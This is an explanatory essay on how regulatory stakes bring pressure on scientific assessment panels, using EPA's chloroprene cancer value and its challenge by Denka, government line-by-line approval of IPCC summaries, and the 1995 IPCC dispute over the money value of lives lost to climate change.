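# Pressure on scientific assessment panels when their numbers carry regulatory consequences

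## How a panel's number comes to bind anyone

Governments ask scientists to estimate how much cancer a chemical causes, how much pesticide residue a person can safely eat, or how likely a reactor is to fail. An assessment panel is a group of experts who judge what the evidence shows, while officials decide what to do about it. This division of labour gets harder to maintain once a permit, a trade dispute or a cost-benefit analysis (a comparison, in money, of what a rule costs and what harm it prevents) depends on the estimate, because people then gain or lose by it. Pressure on a panel means an attempt to change its output, membership, procedure or existence because of the output's consequences, rather than because of new evidence or argument. Most of the long-running disputes concern chemicals, food, climate and nuclear power. The same problem would arise for artificial intelligence if a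 government used an estimated probability of AI catastrophe in the cost-benefit analysis of AI rules.

### From female mice to a factory fence

Manufacturers make neoprene, the synthetic rubber used in wetsuits and car parts, from a chemical called chloroprene. Only one plant in the United States, in LaPlace, Louisiana, did so. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a toxicity value for chloroprene through the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), its central programme for estimating how much harm a given amount of a chemical causes. The value was an inhalation unit risk, which is the estimated extra lifetime cancer risk from continuously breathing air with one microgram of the substance per cubic metre.

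Vandenberg (2016), in *EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Assessment of Chloroprene*, a memo to a regional office of the agency, set out the derivation. Tumours in female mice gave a unit risk of 3 in 10,000. EPA scientists had concluded that chloroprene causes cancer by way of genetic mutations, and an adjustment for this raised the figure to 5 in 10,000. The rest is multiplication:

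lifetime cancer risk = unit risk × concentration in the air

EPA's air programme generally treats 100 in a million as the upper limit of acceptable risk. Dividing that risk by 0.0005 per microgram per cubic metre gives a concentration of 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre. For a risk of one in a million, the concentration is 0.002. Vandenberg added that the memo was "neither binding on any party nor establishes any obligations", and the number alone did not require anyone to act.

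The value had consequences because of how EPA used it. In 2015, the year before the memo, the agency's nationwide screening of air pollution used it to estimate local cancer risk. The Intercept (2022) reported that the estimate for one census tract near the plant was 777 cases per million people, then the highest in the country. In April 2024 the agency issued a rule for chemical plants. According to EPA (2024), a neoprene producer must measure chloroprene at its fence, and if the annual average exceeds 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre, it must find the cause and make repairs. These requirements applied to only one factory in the country, which was to start monitoring 90 days after the rule took effect.

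EPA set the limit at 0.3 rather than 0.2. By the unit risk, 0.3 corresponds to 150 in a million, so the agency did not simply copy the scientists' arithmetic into the rule. According to an exemption request from the plant's owner, Denka Performance Elastomer, EPA wanted the level as low as possible and based it on what the monitors could detect. Other chemical plants got a looser level of 0.8, which EPA derived from the technology standards in the rule. The expert estimate was the reason for stricter treatment of neoprene plants, but practical considerations strongly influenced the figure EPA chose.

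Denka's parent company suspended production in May 2025. Chemical Processing's *Denka Suspends US Chloroprene Rubber Production, Cites Emissions, Cost Pressures* (2025) lists the stated reasons, among them the cost of pollution controls, a shortage of qualified staff and higher energy costs, so the shutdown is poor evidence of the number's effect on its own. The government has since relaxed enforcement and regulation without needing to change the 2010 value. It dropped a separate lawsuit over the plant's emissions two years after filing it, according to Chemistry World's *US drops chloroprene emissions lawsuit against Denka*. By August 2026 it had exempted scores of facilities from the 2024 rule and was rewriting it, according to SEJ's *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026).

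### The four steps of a risk assessment

EPA has long divided risk assessment into four steps, each of which requires judgment as well as data. Its deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), restated the steps in the memorandum that turned the agency away from IRIS.

In hazard identification, assessors judge whether a substance can cause the harm at all, usually by weighing several kinds of evidence. For chloroprene, EPA had worker studies that pointed to liver cancer and possibly lung cancer, animal studies with tumours in many organs, and a chemical structure close to that of two known carcinogens. It concluded that chloroprene was "likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it in 1999 as "possibly carcinogenic". Vandenberg called the two findings similar, which is fair as toxicology, though a company's lawyer would argue that the difference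 matters. The consultancy Ramboll Environ, in a presentation on the Louisiana plant, argued that the worker studies showed no excess of either cancer.

Dose-response assessment estimates how much harm a given exposure causes. The National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025) lists the choices Texas regulators make in such an assessment: which studies to rely on, how the chemical is thought to act in the body, how to measure the dose, which point in the data to start from, how to convert that point into a human equivalent, and how to extend the curve down to lower exposures. The last choice matters because laboratory animals and factory workers typically breathe far more of a chemical than people living near a factory do. The same observations can be reasonably consistent with either a straight line down to zero,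 which implies some risk at any exposure, or a curve with a threshold, which implies no risk below it.

Consultants at Ramboll Environ used data on how differently mice and humans process chloroprene to derive a unit risk 156 times lower than EPA's. Their figure would raise the concentration that carries a risk of 100 in a million from 0.2 to about 31 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly a hundred times the level at which the 2024 rule requires repairs.

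Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people take in, by what route and for how long. The unit risk is based on breathing one concentration continuously for 70 years, which doesn't quite match anyone's actual exposure. Analysts also have to decide whose emissions to count. For the proposed version of the 2024 rule, EPA added up the cancer risk from all large facilities in communities within about six miles of the plants, including facilities the rule would not cover. Counting only the regulated equipment would have produced a lower estimate.

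Risk characterization combines the other three steps into a statement that officials can use. Someone must choose whether to report the risk to the most exposed person or the average one, and whether to give a range or a single figure. The result for a place can also change for reasons that originate elsewhere. In the 2018 edition of EPA's national screening, the estimate for the parish around the Louisiana plant rose to 1,505 per million. That edition included a revised assessment of another chemical in the local air, ethylene oxide.

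IRIS covered the first two steps, hazard and dose-response assessment, and EPA's regulatory offices did most of the work on exposure and characterization. The first two steps involve policy as well as science. Fotouhi's memorandum lists several choices made in them as "science policy judgments", including what safety margins to use, which responses are adverse, which population to protect and what shape the curve takes. Critics who complain that a panel has made a policy choice will therefore often be right, whatever their motives.

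### Five degrees of legal force

Legal force is the degree to which a decision-maker must follow a panel's number or justify departing from it. Five degrees cover most cases.

1. Persuasion only. Nobody has to use the estimate. The World Health Organization's classification of chloroprene is of this kind, and so are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, even though governments approve their summaries line by line.
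2. An input that an agency chooses to use. IRIS values belong here. They are not regulations, but an agency can build a regulation on one, and it can also stop. EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act never allowed the extra risk review behind its 2024 ethylene oxide standards, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026).
3. An input to cost-benefit analysis. The estimate becomes a sum of money on one side of a ledger, and the rule may stand or fall by the total.
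4. A presumption in a trade or court dispute. World trade law presumes that a food safety measure is lawful if it conforms to the international standard, so a country that wants a stricter limit has to defend it.
5. A number that an official must follow or explain rejecting. When EPA proposes national air quality standards, the Clean Air Act obliges it to explain any important departure from the recommendations of its scientific advisers.

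Here is an example of the third degree, with invented figures. Suppose a rule spares each of 100,000 people a 100-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer, preventing ten expected deaths. Agencies multiply the number of expected deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life, the sum they use for preventing one expected death. At $10 million each, the benefit is $100 million, and a rule that costs $70 million passes. If the toxicity value is halved, the benefit drops to $50 million and the rule fails, although the cost estimate and the law haven't changed.

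The chloroprene value never fully entered EPA's cost-benefit analysis of the 2024 rule, because the agency could not put a full dollar value on the cancers prevented. EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $1.8 billion up to 2038 and that the benefit from reduced smog would be either $77 million or $690 million, depending on the health effects it counted. The cancer estimate affected the rule indirectly, as an input to the risk-based standards.

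The list is ordered by formal obligation, which may not match practical effect. An official who has to explain departing from a panel's number can sometimes do so in a paragraph. Yet a value that an agency was free to ignore helped subject a factory to a strict new duty with a 90-day deadline.

### Where pressure can enter

Wording is the easiest thing to contest, since replacing "likely" with "possibly" can change what a regulator feels able to do without any change in the data. The choice of method is more technical and often matters more, judging by the factor of 156. Someone who expects to lose on both can try to influence who sits on the panel.

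Opponents can also try to delay an estimate or the duties that result from it. An estimate binds nobody unless it becomes final, and each further round of review postpones that. Denka sought to delay a duty when it asked for two more years to meet the fence monitoring requirements.

A rival estimate, such as Ramboll Environ's, gives an official who dislikes the panel's number something respectable to cite. Texas has its own cancer value for ethylene oxide and uses such values in air permits, so that rival estimate has government backing. Litigants can challenge either the number itself or the duty based on it. Denka Performance Elastomer (2023) challenged the number when it sued EPA over the chloroprene value. In the government's emissions case, Denka challenged the duty, pointing out that EPA had tolerated higher cancer risks elsewhere without calling them an emergency. That argument would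 hold even if the unit risk were exactly right.

The bluntest form of pressure is to cut a programme's funding severely, or to close it and give its work to others. A legislature or minister can do this without contesting any particular estimate, and it affects every future number, including those for chemicals that nobody has yet quarrelled about.

### Telling pressure from criticism

Every one of these openings is also open to people with a good scientific point. Panels make mistakes, and the party with most to lose has the best reason to look for them. Self-interest therefore cannot settle the matter. Three questions do better:

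- Does the critic bring new evidence or a new argument?
- Is the criticism open to review, so that others can check it and answer?
- Would the critic accept the same method if it gave the opposite answer?

As part of its campaign against EPA's chloroprene value, Denka Performance Elastomer (2018) sent the agency a request arguing that the value overstated the human risk because EPA had ignored large differences in how mice and humans take up and process chloroprene. Toxicologists can test that argument. A few lines later, the company complained that the value had "directly harmed" it as the owner of the plant. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on what chloroprene does to people.

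The campaign also does well on openness. Denka filed a further request with new analyses in July 2021, and EPA (2022) declined in writing to change the value. Anyone can read the exchange, whereas a telephone call to a minister would have left much less to examine.

The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that usually hasn't happened. The best available evidence is conduct in other cases. If a company defends models of mouse and human metabolism when they lower a risk estimate and attacks them when they raise one, the method was never its real concern. The filings on chloroprene can't show whether a company does this, so it is reasonable to treat the scientific objection as legitimate criticism from an interested party and leave the third question unresolved. The same questions apply to residents, campaigners and officials who want a higher number.

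Denka's exemption request falls outside the test. The company argued that the technology was not available and that national security required a domestic source of neoprene. Neither argument was an attempt to change the panel's finding. Openly opposing a rule without trying to change the estimate is ordinary politics, and calling it pressure on science would make the term too broad to be useful.

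### Campbell's law and Porter's reversal

Numbers come under pressure when decisions depend on them. The social psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known explanation in the 1970s, in a paper on how governments evaluate their own programmes. Campbell's law, as it is called, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt the indicator will be to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. He
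 compared two sets of figures from Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count despite elaborate precautions but trusted the census, which had few. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Campbell's law fits assessment panels only in part. Many of his cases involve people who produce the figures by which others judge them, such as police departments that fail to record complaints in order to raise the share of crimes solved. Toxicologists on a panel are in a different position, because their pay does not rise with the toxicity value they set. The law's claim that using a number for decisions creates pressure to corrupt it therefore applies to panels more readily than its claim that such use distorts the process being measured. Campbell also admitted that his evidence was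 mostly anecdotal. The US census and the cost-of-living index seemed to him relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

The historian Theodore Porter has argued that causation also runs the other way. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and the article "Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity" (1996), he traced American cost-benefit analysis to the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The engineers worked towards uniform rules because powerful rivals kept challenging their judgment, not because they had any special love of calculation. A flood control act of 1936 barred any project whose benefits did not exceed its costs, and opponents soon learned to argue in those terms. Railways and electricity companies sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's freight forecasts and interest rates. Porter notes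 that they won few of these disputes but made official discretion very hard to defend.

The Corps's worst fight was with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both agencies wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project would be assigned based on the balance between irrigation and flood control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed one side and President Roosevelt the other, and the quarrel lasted more than a decade. Afterwards the government pressed for uniform methods and brought in academic economists to apply them.

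In Florin and Porter's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter described professionals who would have used their expertise flexibly if sceptical outsiders had left them alone. A group secure in its standing has less need of protection from such outsiders. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, cites his example of high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on what they know of one another's judgment.

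Campbell's and Porter's accounts are compatible, and together they describe a loop. Distrust pushes officials towards a numerical rule, the rule raises the stakes of the number, and opponents then dispute its inputs. At the Kings River, the political contest continued after the directive, which gave both agencies a reason to fight over how to measure a benefit. Nobody should expect a number to remove the politics, but it may still be worth having because a disputed method is at least visible.

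### Cases that are known because people fought over them

The dispute over chloroprene produced many petitions, replies and court filings because a company with a great deal to lose kept contesting one value. IRIS holds values for several hundred chemicals, and most of them have no such record, so the famous disputes cannot show how often pressure occurs. The lack of a record also doesn't prove that a panel worked without pressure. Its members may have softened a finding because they expected trouble, or somebody may have got what they wanted in a private meeting.

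A well-documented case can show how pressure works, and sometimes whether it grew when a panel's number gained legal force. Testing for that growth means comparing the pressure on one panel before and after its number acquired consequences, with the science much the same. Chloroprene comes close to allowing this. EPA published the value in 2010, and Denka challenged it in 2018, 2021 and 2023, after the 2015 screening had used it to estimate local cancer risk. But Denka bought the plant from DuPont only in November 2015, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the new owner from that of the new use of the number.

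## Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

Denka had to contest EPA's chloroprene value from outside the agency, whereas interested parties take part directly in approving the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. Volunteer scientists write the reports, and governments with large stakes in the conclusions then agree on every sentence of the summary. Nobody is legally required to act on the summary, but delegates still argue for hours over single words because many of them also negotiate under the UN climate treaty, where other countries will quote it back at them.

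### From draft to final gavel

The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways of cutting emissions), and a synthesis report draws on all three. A working group's full report can exceed 1,000 pages. Most users read only its summary for policymakers, which is about 30 pages long when governments receive it. Hughes and De Pryck have both watched approval sessions, and they describe much the same process in *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) and *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck).

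1. Governments agree an outline of the report. Some try to keep subjects out even at this point, and oil producers have opposed the words "fossil fuel".
2. Scientists write the chapters. A smaller team, usually two authors from each chapter, drafts the summary.
3. Governments send written comments on the draft summary. Once the last comments arrive, the team has about two weeks to revise.
4. Delegates and authors meet in a plenary session, normally for five days. The text appears on a screen, the relevant authors explain the evidence from the podium, and delegates propose changes.
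5. If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair sends them into a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the hall. A wider dispute goes to a contact group, a scheduled meeting chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
6. The wording returns to the plenary and passes when nobody asks for the floor.

Some disputes remain after all six steps. A dissenting government can then put its view in a footnote or in the minutes, though few want their names in the summary itself. Otherwise the delegates agree to delete the passage.

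The authors have no vote, but in practice a change needs their consent. They judge whether proposed wording fits the chapter behind it, and De Pryck notes that overriding them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. According to an IPCC factsheet, they are there to keep every change consistent with the full report.

This protection lets authors stop governments from inserting a claim that the chapters contradict, but not from deleting one that the chapters support, because a summary that omits a true sentence is still consistent with the report. As a last resort, authors can resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author in the 2014 cycle, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides settled the text the next day.

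Consensus can also isolate an objector. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban rejected wording that others had worked out with the authors in a contact group no Saudi had attended. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". According to Hughes, Saudi Arabia then faced a footnote naming it alone and withdrew the objection.

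The full chapters go through a lighter procedure called acceptance. Governments agree that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject, without reviewing them line by line. Afterwards the authors may correct small errors and make any changes needed for consistency with the approved summary. That last rule seems backwards, since the chapters are supposed to support the summary. Even so, delegates cannot change most of the detailed findings.

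### Stakes and tempers since 1990

The record only partly supports the idea that IPCC sessions were calmer early on, when their summaries had fewer consequences. In 1990, before the climate treaty existed, delegates from 35 countries approved the first summary on physical science in three days, in a meeting that participants called collegial. But a session that year on an overview of all three reports nearly collapsed. It ended a day late, at four in the morning, with most of the delegates shouting at each other on the podium. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted a mention of possible benefits to farming, and Brazil brought a new study disputing the report's account of tropical deforestation.

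Governments could already see a treaty coming, so the overview may have mattered to them in a way the physics did not. But the overview also dealt with who causes emissions and what to do about them, subjects that would probably have divided governments under any procedure. In the next cycle, governments needed an extra session to settle a single summary because the authors had valued lives in poor countries less than lives in rich ones.

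Government objections have shifted from the cause of warming to the remedies. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, for instance by dropping "very". During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, observers recorded Saudi Arabia asking seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so adding the word leaves room to keep burning fossil fuels with carbon capture.

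Few countries can keep up such a campaign. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended at least one approval of a synthesis report typically sent a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once. She also counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, mentioned each government in its accounts of the three working group sessions of 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

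### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on mitigation. The 1992 climate treaty has a fixed list of developed countries, Annex I, and under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol only listed countries took on numerical limits. By 2014 negotiators were working on a successor to Kyoto, which became the Paris Agreement. One of their hardest questions was whether to keep the division between listed countries and the rest.

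The draft also grouped countries by income. Unlike the treaty's list, these groups change as countries grow richer. A chart by income therefore shows the fast-growing economies as a separate group with rising emissions, which could lead readers to ask why those countries have no emissions limits.

The dispute was foreseeable from the written comments. One government called a sentence on the responsibility of developed countries biased, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft focused on the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term totals and emissions per person. Another commenter asked the authors to delete a phrase stating that the Kyoto Protocol did not regulate the fast-growing emissions of unlisted countries. Most of these objections were about which facts to emphasize rather than whether the data were right.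 Annual national totals and cumulative emissions per person can both be accurate but suggest that different countries are most responsible.

A contact group met over three days but failed to reach agreement, and the delegates then deleted the disputed figures and all the accompanying text. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) counts three, along with ten panels. The opponents of income categories said openly that they feared policymakers would draw on the summary when negotiating the new agreement. This is about as clear a case of pressure as the record offers, because they objected to how the figures would be used, not to their accuracy. The developed countries that favoured income categories were no more impartial, since they had the opposite interest in the same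 negotiation.

The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The disputed material included a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped draft the section, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leadership and later published it on his blog with the deleted text. He wrote that government representatives, meeting "behind closed doors in small groups", had tried to suppress passages that might hurt their negotiating positions. Some commentators took this as an attack on climate science. In a follow-up published in Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he said he had criticised only the way governments approved that one section.

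Other authors took the dispute to the journal Science, which printed the deleted figures, but they disagreed about the remedy. David Victor and two co-authors wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and the longer technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down. Navroz Dubash and two others stressed that any way of presenting data has political implications, and wanted scientists and governments to work more closely together. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx described scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators.

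If a grouping of countries is a neutral finding, governments removed information they disliked. But if every grouping suggests who should pay, the authors had entered a negotiation, perhaps without meaning to. Deletion was a poor response in either case. Printing several groupings side by side would have met the fairest part of the objection, whereas the final text gave readers less information than any one of the charts would have. Hughes regards the authors' protests as largely symbolic, because the governments had already kept the material out of the document they would negotiate from.

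### Interlaken, March 2023

Governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth cycle's synthesis report. They were due to finish on Friday 17 March but took until Sunday. Jordans (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, attributed the delay to a battle between rich and developing countries over emissions targets and financial aid. Delegates from the European Union and large countries including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil spent the weekend bargaining over key phrases.

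Governments disagreed over how to explain the shortfall in climate aid. Bomzan (2023), in *Strong push at IPCC by North to fudge lack of climate finance*, described developed countries trying to replace wording about money they had not delivered with wording about "barriers" to obtaining finance. The change would spread the blame, whereas the original wording implies that donors broke a promise. Bomzan wrote for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, so the description comes from one side. The approved summary still records that in 2018 the money flowing from developed to developing countries was below the $100 billion a year promised for 2020.

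The overrun affected who took part. Most developing-country delegates had left the venue by the final approval, and according to the Third World Network only a handful remained, from China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Cuba. A rule that treats silence as consent disadvantages delegates who have left, so delay can favour a well-staffed delegation even if nobody planned it.

Observers judged the outcome differently. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* drew on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin and concluded that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the message. IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, found that no single delegation had dominated. Both can be right, because several governments may each soften the sentences that concern them without any of them controlling the whole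 text. The scientists had broadly agreed on the longer, 85-page report, according to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*. The disputes were over the short text that governments had to approve.

### How much the text changes

Accounts of the approval sessions tend to come from people with a grievance. For more systematic evidence, Mach and colleagues compared the draft sent to governments with the final text for all eight summaries of the 2007 and 2014 cycles. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. In the 2014 cycle, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

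They classified all 886 changes to one of the eight summaries, the 2014 one on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them in response to written comments before the session opened, and the other 288 came during the session. Each change could have up to two purposes, and the mix of purposes differed between the two stages.

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
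| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Fuller range of examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Judging by these figures, most government review looks like rigorous editing. One weakness of the classification is that the team relied on its own knowledge of why each change was made, and one of the four researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary. "Policy relevance" could also cover both examples that help a minister plan and examples that a minister finds convenient, and the count does not separate them.

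The Berlin summary grew by 27% even though it lost its figures and two thirds of a section, so total length is also a poor measure of what was cut. The number of words deleted for each word added is a better one. It was 0.33 for Berlin and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, against 0.07 to 0.17 for the other six. The two sessions with the highest ratios were also known for bad feeling. Mach and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because IPCC authors may already have rewritten these drafts heavily before the session, which could have soured the delegates' mood.

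Controversial passages more often grew than shrank. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming, which the press had seized on, went from 54 words to 128. In the same cycle, governments expanded a box in the impacts summary by a third and deleted one in the synthesis summary, though both were about the treaty's aim of preventing dangerous climate change. The topic alone evidently does not decide the outcome, and Mach and colleagues attribute much of it to how the chairs manage a session.

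### Whose comments succeed

In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, a paper on the website of the Political Economy of International Organizations conference, Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied which governments get the changes they want. They collected all 4,954 written comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Research assistants compared the text before and after revision and recorded whether the authors had acted on each comment and whether any text had been deleted as a result. Each paragraph of the draft cites chapters of the full report, so the researchers could identify which authors had handled a comment and the countries where those authors worked.

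Authors acted on 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion. The United States had a success rate of 37% and Australia 43%. Some requests were self-interested. Argentina asked to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", but the authors left the text unchanged. Other comments were useful. The United States asked why solar panels and onshore wind turbines of equal total capacity produced such different shares of electricity, and the authors added an explanation.

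The main finding is that a government's comments are more likely to succeed when academics working in its country helped write the passage. The statistical model compares comments on the same passage and allows for each country's general success rate. It predicts a 43% chance of success when none of the authors are academics working in the government's country, and 63% when about a third are. The chance of a deletion rises from 4% to 8%, though that result is statistically weak. Governments did not concentrate their comments on passages that their own researchers had written, and purely editorial comments showed no such advantage.

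Crippa and Bayer think favouritism comes from career incentives rather than government pressure on scientists. An academic whose topic features in the summary may gain standing, appointments and a better chance of national funding. Authors employed outside research, including those in government ministries, showed no clear favouritism, although they should have been the most responsive to direct orders. Of 225 authors who answered the researchers' survey, 49% had faced a conflict between the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard others describe one.

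An experiment in the same survey did not support the idea. Authors saw six invented sentences, each with an invented government comment whose nationality the researchers varied. Academics were no more likely to accept comments attributed to their own country's government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors behave differently when they decide alone and without the full report to refer to, but they acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation afterwards. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect.

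The home advantage is well documented, but it may reflect expertise as much as ambition. A country with a strong research community in energy systems, for example, will supply more authors on energy and will probably also write better comments on it. The model cannot exclude this explanation because it adjusts for each country's average and each passage's average, but not for a country's strength in a particular subject. The data also stop before the plenary, where governments can delete text that the authors have refused to change.

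### Ownership or dilution

In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the approval process "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on the people who have to use them. Katharine Mach told Carnegie Science that agreeing on every sentence builds ownership of the science among governments as well as researchers. A government that has approved a sentence will find that sentence awkward to dispute at a climate summit. Campaigners have also begun to use the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, which gives the summaries more force than their formal status suggests.

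Governments may still distance themselves from a summary they have approved. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on a summary about 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit weeks later, it sided with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, which had also approved the summary, against "welcoming" the report.

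De Pryck accepts that most government comments make the text clearer. But she worries about the passages that would matter most to negotiators, because governments tend to remove references to particular actors and sectors. A process meant to make the reports relevant to policy can therefore make them less relevant. John Houghton, a former co-chair, wrote in 2007 that no wording had ever changed for political or ideological reasons. Nobody can defend that as a general claim after Berlin, where the objectors stated a political reason.

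The two views describe different kinds of statement. Line-by-line approval usually leaves statements about the physical climate intact, often with more explanation, but it puts at risk statements that bear on one group of countries' obligations. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what governments would do with a summary they had not approved, which the word counts in Mach and colleagues' study cannot show.

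### What authors leave out beforehand

Comparing drafts misses anything the authors never wrote. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues, including the historian Naomi Oreskes, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they lean towards low estimates even when nobody asks them to. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* makes a similar case about the IPCC, arguing that underestimates are less likely than overestimates to damage a scientist's reputation and that the search for agreement excludes high-end figures.

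There is some direct evidence that authors anticipate objections in the plenary. De Pryck reports that they use government comments to identify likely "red lines", and that this may lead to self-censorship. Working group leaders choose the drafting team partly for its ability to get a text through the session. But authors sometimes keep material they know is contested. In Berlin, they brought the income categories to the plenary even though governments had already objected in writing.

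Low forecasts are harder to interpret. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because the authors found too little published work to estimate it. This lowered the range, but the decision followed an ordinary scientific rule about evidence. Such caution would produce understatement even on a panel without government review. To show that anticipated pressure plays a part, researchers would have to compare scientists' private estimates with the figures they agree to publish, ideally on panels with and without government approval. Until then, it is plausible that the IPCC understates some risks, but the link to governments is largely conjecture.

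### The seventh cycle

The IPCC's current cycle runs from 2023 to 2029 and includes a special report on cities. In 2026 the IPCC invited experts to review the first draft of the new report on physical science, so the line-by-line sessions on the main reports are still to come. In Lima in October 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the main reports should appear. Some countries insisted on publication in time for the Paris Agreement's 2028 review of progress. The IPCC is also examining its own rules, and its leadership discussed members' proposals in Geneva in February, according to its *Review of Principles* (2026).

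In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and from the climate treaty. The country had supplied 23 authors for the 2022 mitigation report and 540 comments on its draft summary, more of each than any other country. The withdrawal takes away American expertise, although American scientists can still take part if an observer organisation such as a university nominates them. It also removes the American veto, because consensus requires agreement only among the governments present.

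## The 1995 dispute over the money value of a life lost to climate change

The governments' extra session in 1995 was about a report on the economics of climate change, part of the IPCC's second assessment. A team led by David Pearce, an environmental economist at University College London, wrote a chapter that estimated the damage from warming in money. The damage included human deaths, and the team valued a death in a rich country at up to fifteen times a death in a poor one.

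### How the team priced the damage

The economists estimated the losses in a single future year, around 2050 or 2060, when they expected greenhouse gases to reach the equivalent of twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. They assumed 2.5°C of warming and priced each kind of loss, such as farmland, wetlands and lives. The total came to between 1.5% and 2% of gross world product, the market value of the world's annual output. The losses were 1% to 1.5% of output in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2% to 9% elsewhere. Most of the estimates came from the economists Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. Their critics Meyer and Cooper (1995) pointed out in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* that both were members of the team.

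The team valued deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists usually derive from what people will pay to reduce a risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $150 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $1.5 million, and removing the risk would save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1.5 million. People in a poorer country may fear death just as much but be able to spare only $10 each. The same calculation then gives $100,000. The journalist Fred Pearce reported these two values as the top and bottom of the team's range in *Global row over value of human life* (1995).

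Unequal incomes are enough to produce the gap, so an economist can use the method without believing that poor people matter less. But the evidence for the lower values was weak. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on economic and social questions, which governments approved later that year, acknowledged that most of the research came from developed countries and that economists had often extrapolated it to developing ones.

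### What a single value would change

Suppose, with invented figures, that climate change kills 100,000 people in a year, 10,000 in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones. A fifth of the world's population lives in the rich countries.

| Value of each death | Damage in rich countries | Damage in poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million if rich, $100,000 if poor | $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion |
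| $240,000 everywhere (average over those who die) | $2.4 billion | $21.6 billion | $24 billion |
| $380,000 everywhere (average over the whole population) | $3.8 billion | $34.2 billion | $38 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 billion | $135 billion | $150 billion |

With unequal values, the rich countries have a tenth of the deaths but most of the damage. The actual estimates showed a similar pattern. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that OECD countries appeared to suffer twice as much damage as the rest of the world, although they had 20% of its people.

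Valuing every life equally does not necessarily raise the total. Using the average value across those who die leaves the total unchanged but assigns more of it to poor countries, while using the rich-country value for everyone makes the total more than six times as large.

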